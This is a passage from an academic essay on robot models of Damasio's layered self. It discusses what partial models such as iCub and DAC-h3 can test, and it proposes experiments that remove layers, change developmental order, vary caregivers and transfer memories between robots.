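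Each stored episode contains a state before, a situation and a state after, which are the components of Damasio's second-order map. Yet Borotschnig places this agent on the lowest step because nothing in it represents the agent as having those states. Damasio could agree that a record in a database is not a core self, since his map has to represent the body's change while it is happening and make the object stand out. Passing the test for a core self is therefore necessary but not sufficient for having one in Damasio's sense.

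The same agent also has half of an autobiographical self, because it uses its memories to make choices but doesn't attribute them to anyone. The language-model robot describes itself at length, but the description doesn't guide any of its movements. To have a full autobiographical self, a robot would need to use the same memories both to choose its actions and to describe itself.

### What a partial model can test

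Roboticists can fairly answer that these projects didn't have to produce a complete self to be useful. Prescott and Dominey similarly defend robot models of the self because they turn theories that are hard to make tangible into something people can observe. In *Understanding the sense of self through robotics*, Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska describe an emerging view that suitable sensors and layers of predictive models can generate key phenomena of the self.

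Partial models have already been useful in this way. Psychologists had argued that autobiographical memory is important for learning words, predicting the results of actions and answering questions about the past. The iCub showed that one store of events could support all three in practice. A partial model can also show that something is unnecessary, as the G1 did for the stage of confusing oneself with others.

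The defence works only if the model contains the mechanism in question. Damasio's theory concerns a body that has to stay alive, so a robot whose arousal tracks novelty cannot test it, however well the robot explores. Such a robot is a good test of Berlyne's ideas about curiosity. The defence also does not cover the claim about stages, which is about how the layers depend on one another. A model with only one layer cannot test that dependence.

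### Taking away a layer

DAC-h3 would be a reasonable starting point for a better test, because it already has layers, its code is open, and its designers made it easy to add drives. An engineer could replace its drives for knowledge with needs to stay charged and keep its motors cool, then let the robot run down or overheat within safe limits. Its memory would store how each event changed both needs, and the robot would choose its actions partly from that record.

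The experimenter could then remove the lowest layer from a trained robot by fixing its readings of charge and temperature at normal values, and test it on a problem unrelated to its needs, such as remembering in which of two boxes it had hidden a toy. On Damasio's account, the autobiographical self cannot work without the layers beneath it, so the robot should get worse at this task. If it still went to the right box, its memory would not depend on the lowest layer. A failure to recharge on time would prove little, because the robot needs an accurate charge reading to do that.

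Two controls would be necessary. First, removing the memory instead should leave the robot able to keep itself charged and cool, just as patients can lose much of their past and keep a core self. Second, the programmer must not have routed every memory through the readings of charge and temperature. Otherwise, the memory would fail simply because of how it was programmed.

An experiment on a trained robot shows only what its layers depend on once trained. To test whether a higher layer develops from a lower one, the experimenter would have to remove the lower layer before training and see whether the higher one still developed.

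### Changing the order, and the caregiver

Another group of identical robots could receive the same experiences in different orders. One would first learn to look after its body, then learn how people and objects affect it, and then begin to store its history. Another would store events for weeks before it had any needs. A third would have all these capacities from the beginning. All three would then face new objects, new people and a new need.

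If the robot that started with its body did best, the result would support a staged account. If the robot that had every layer from the beginning did just as well, the layers might still be necessary, but acquiring them in stages would not be. Order can matter in a robot, since M3-Neony connected other people's gestures with its own only when its vision started out blurred. But its designers had decided that its vision would improve. Stronger evidence for natural stages would come from a robot that had every layer switched on from the start and still came to rely on its body first, then on what objects did to it, and finally on its past.

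The last experiment would raise identical robots with different caregivers, whereas Lones and colleagues varied only the surroundings. One caregiver would respond to its robot's signals with charge, cooling and touch. The other would give the same total amount of each, but at times unrelated to the signals. Both robots would then meet the same new person. If care shapes the self from the bottom up, the robots should differ first in how they regulate their bodies, then in what they learn to expect from people, and later in which memories they use.

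Robots would also allow a test that is impossible with children. Yoshizawa and Kanai propose to study artificial selves by changing particular memories, moving an agent's memories to a different system, and copying an agent and letting the copies diverge. An experimenter could move the complete memory of the robot with the responsive caregiver into the robot with the unresponsive one and change nothing else. If present memories and their uses make the self, the second robot should begin to treat people much as the first one did. If the autobiography depends on what the body has learned, the second robot should remember a kind caregiver but still behave as though no one would respond. Yoshizawa and Kanai could reply that the memories had changed their role in the new robot and so no longer made up the same self. The experimenter would therefore have to specify beforehand which choices would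 count as acting on the old memories.
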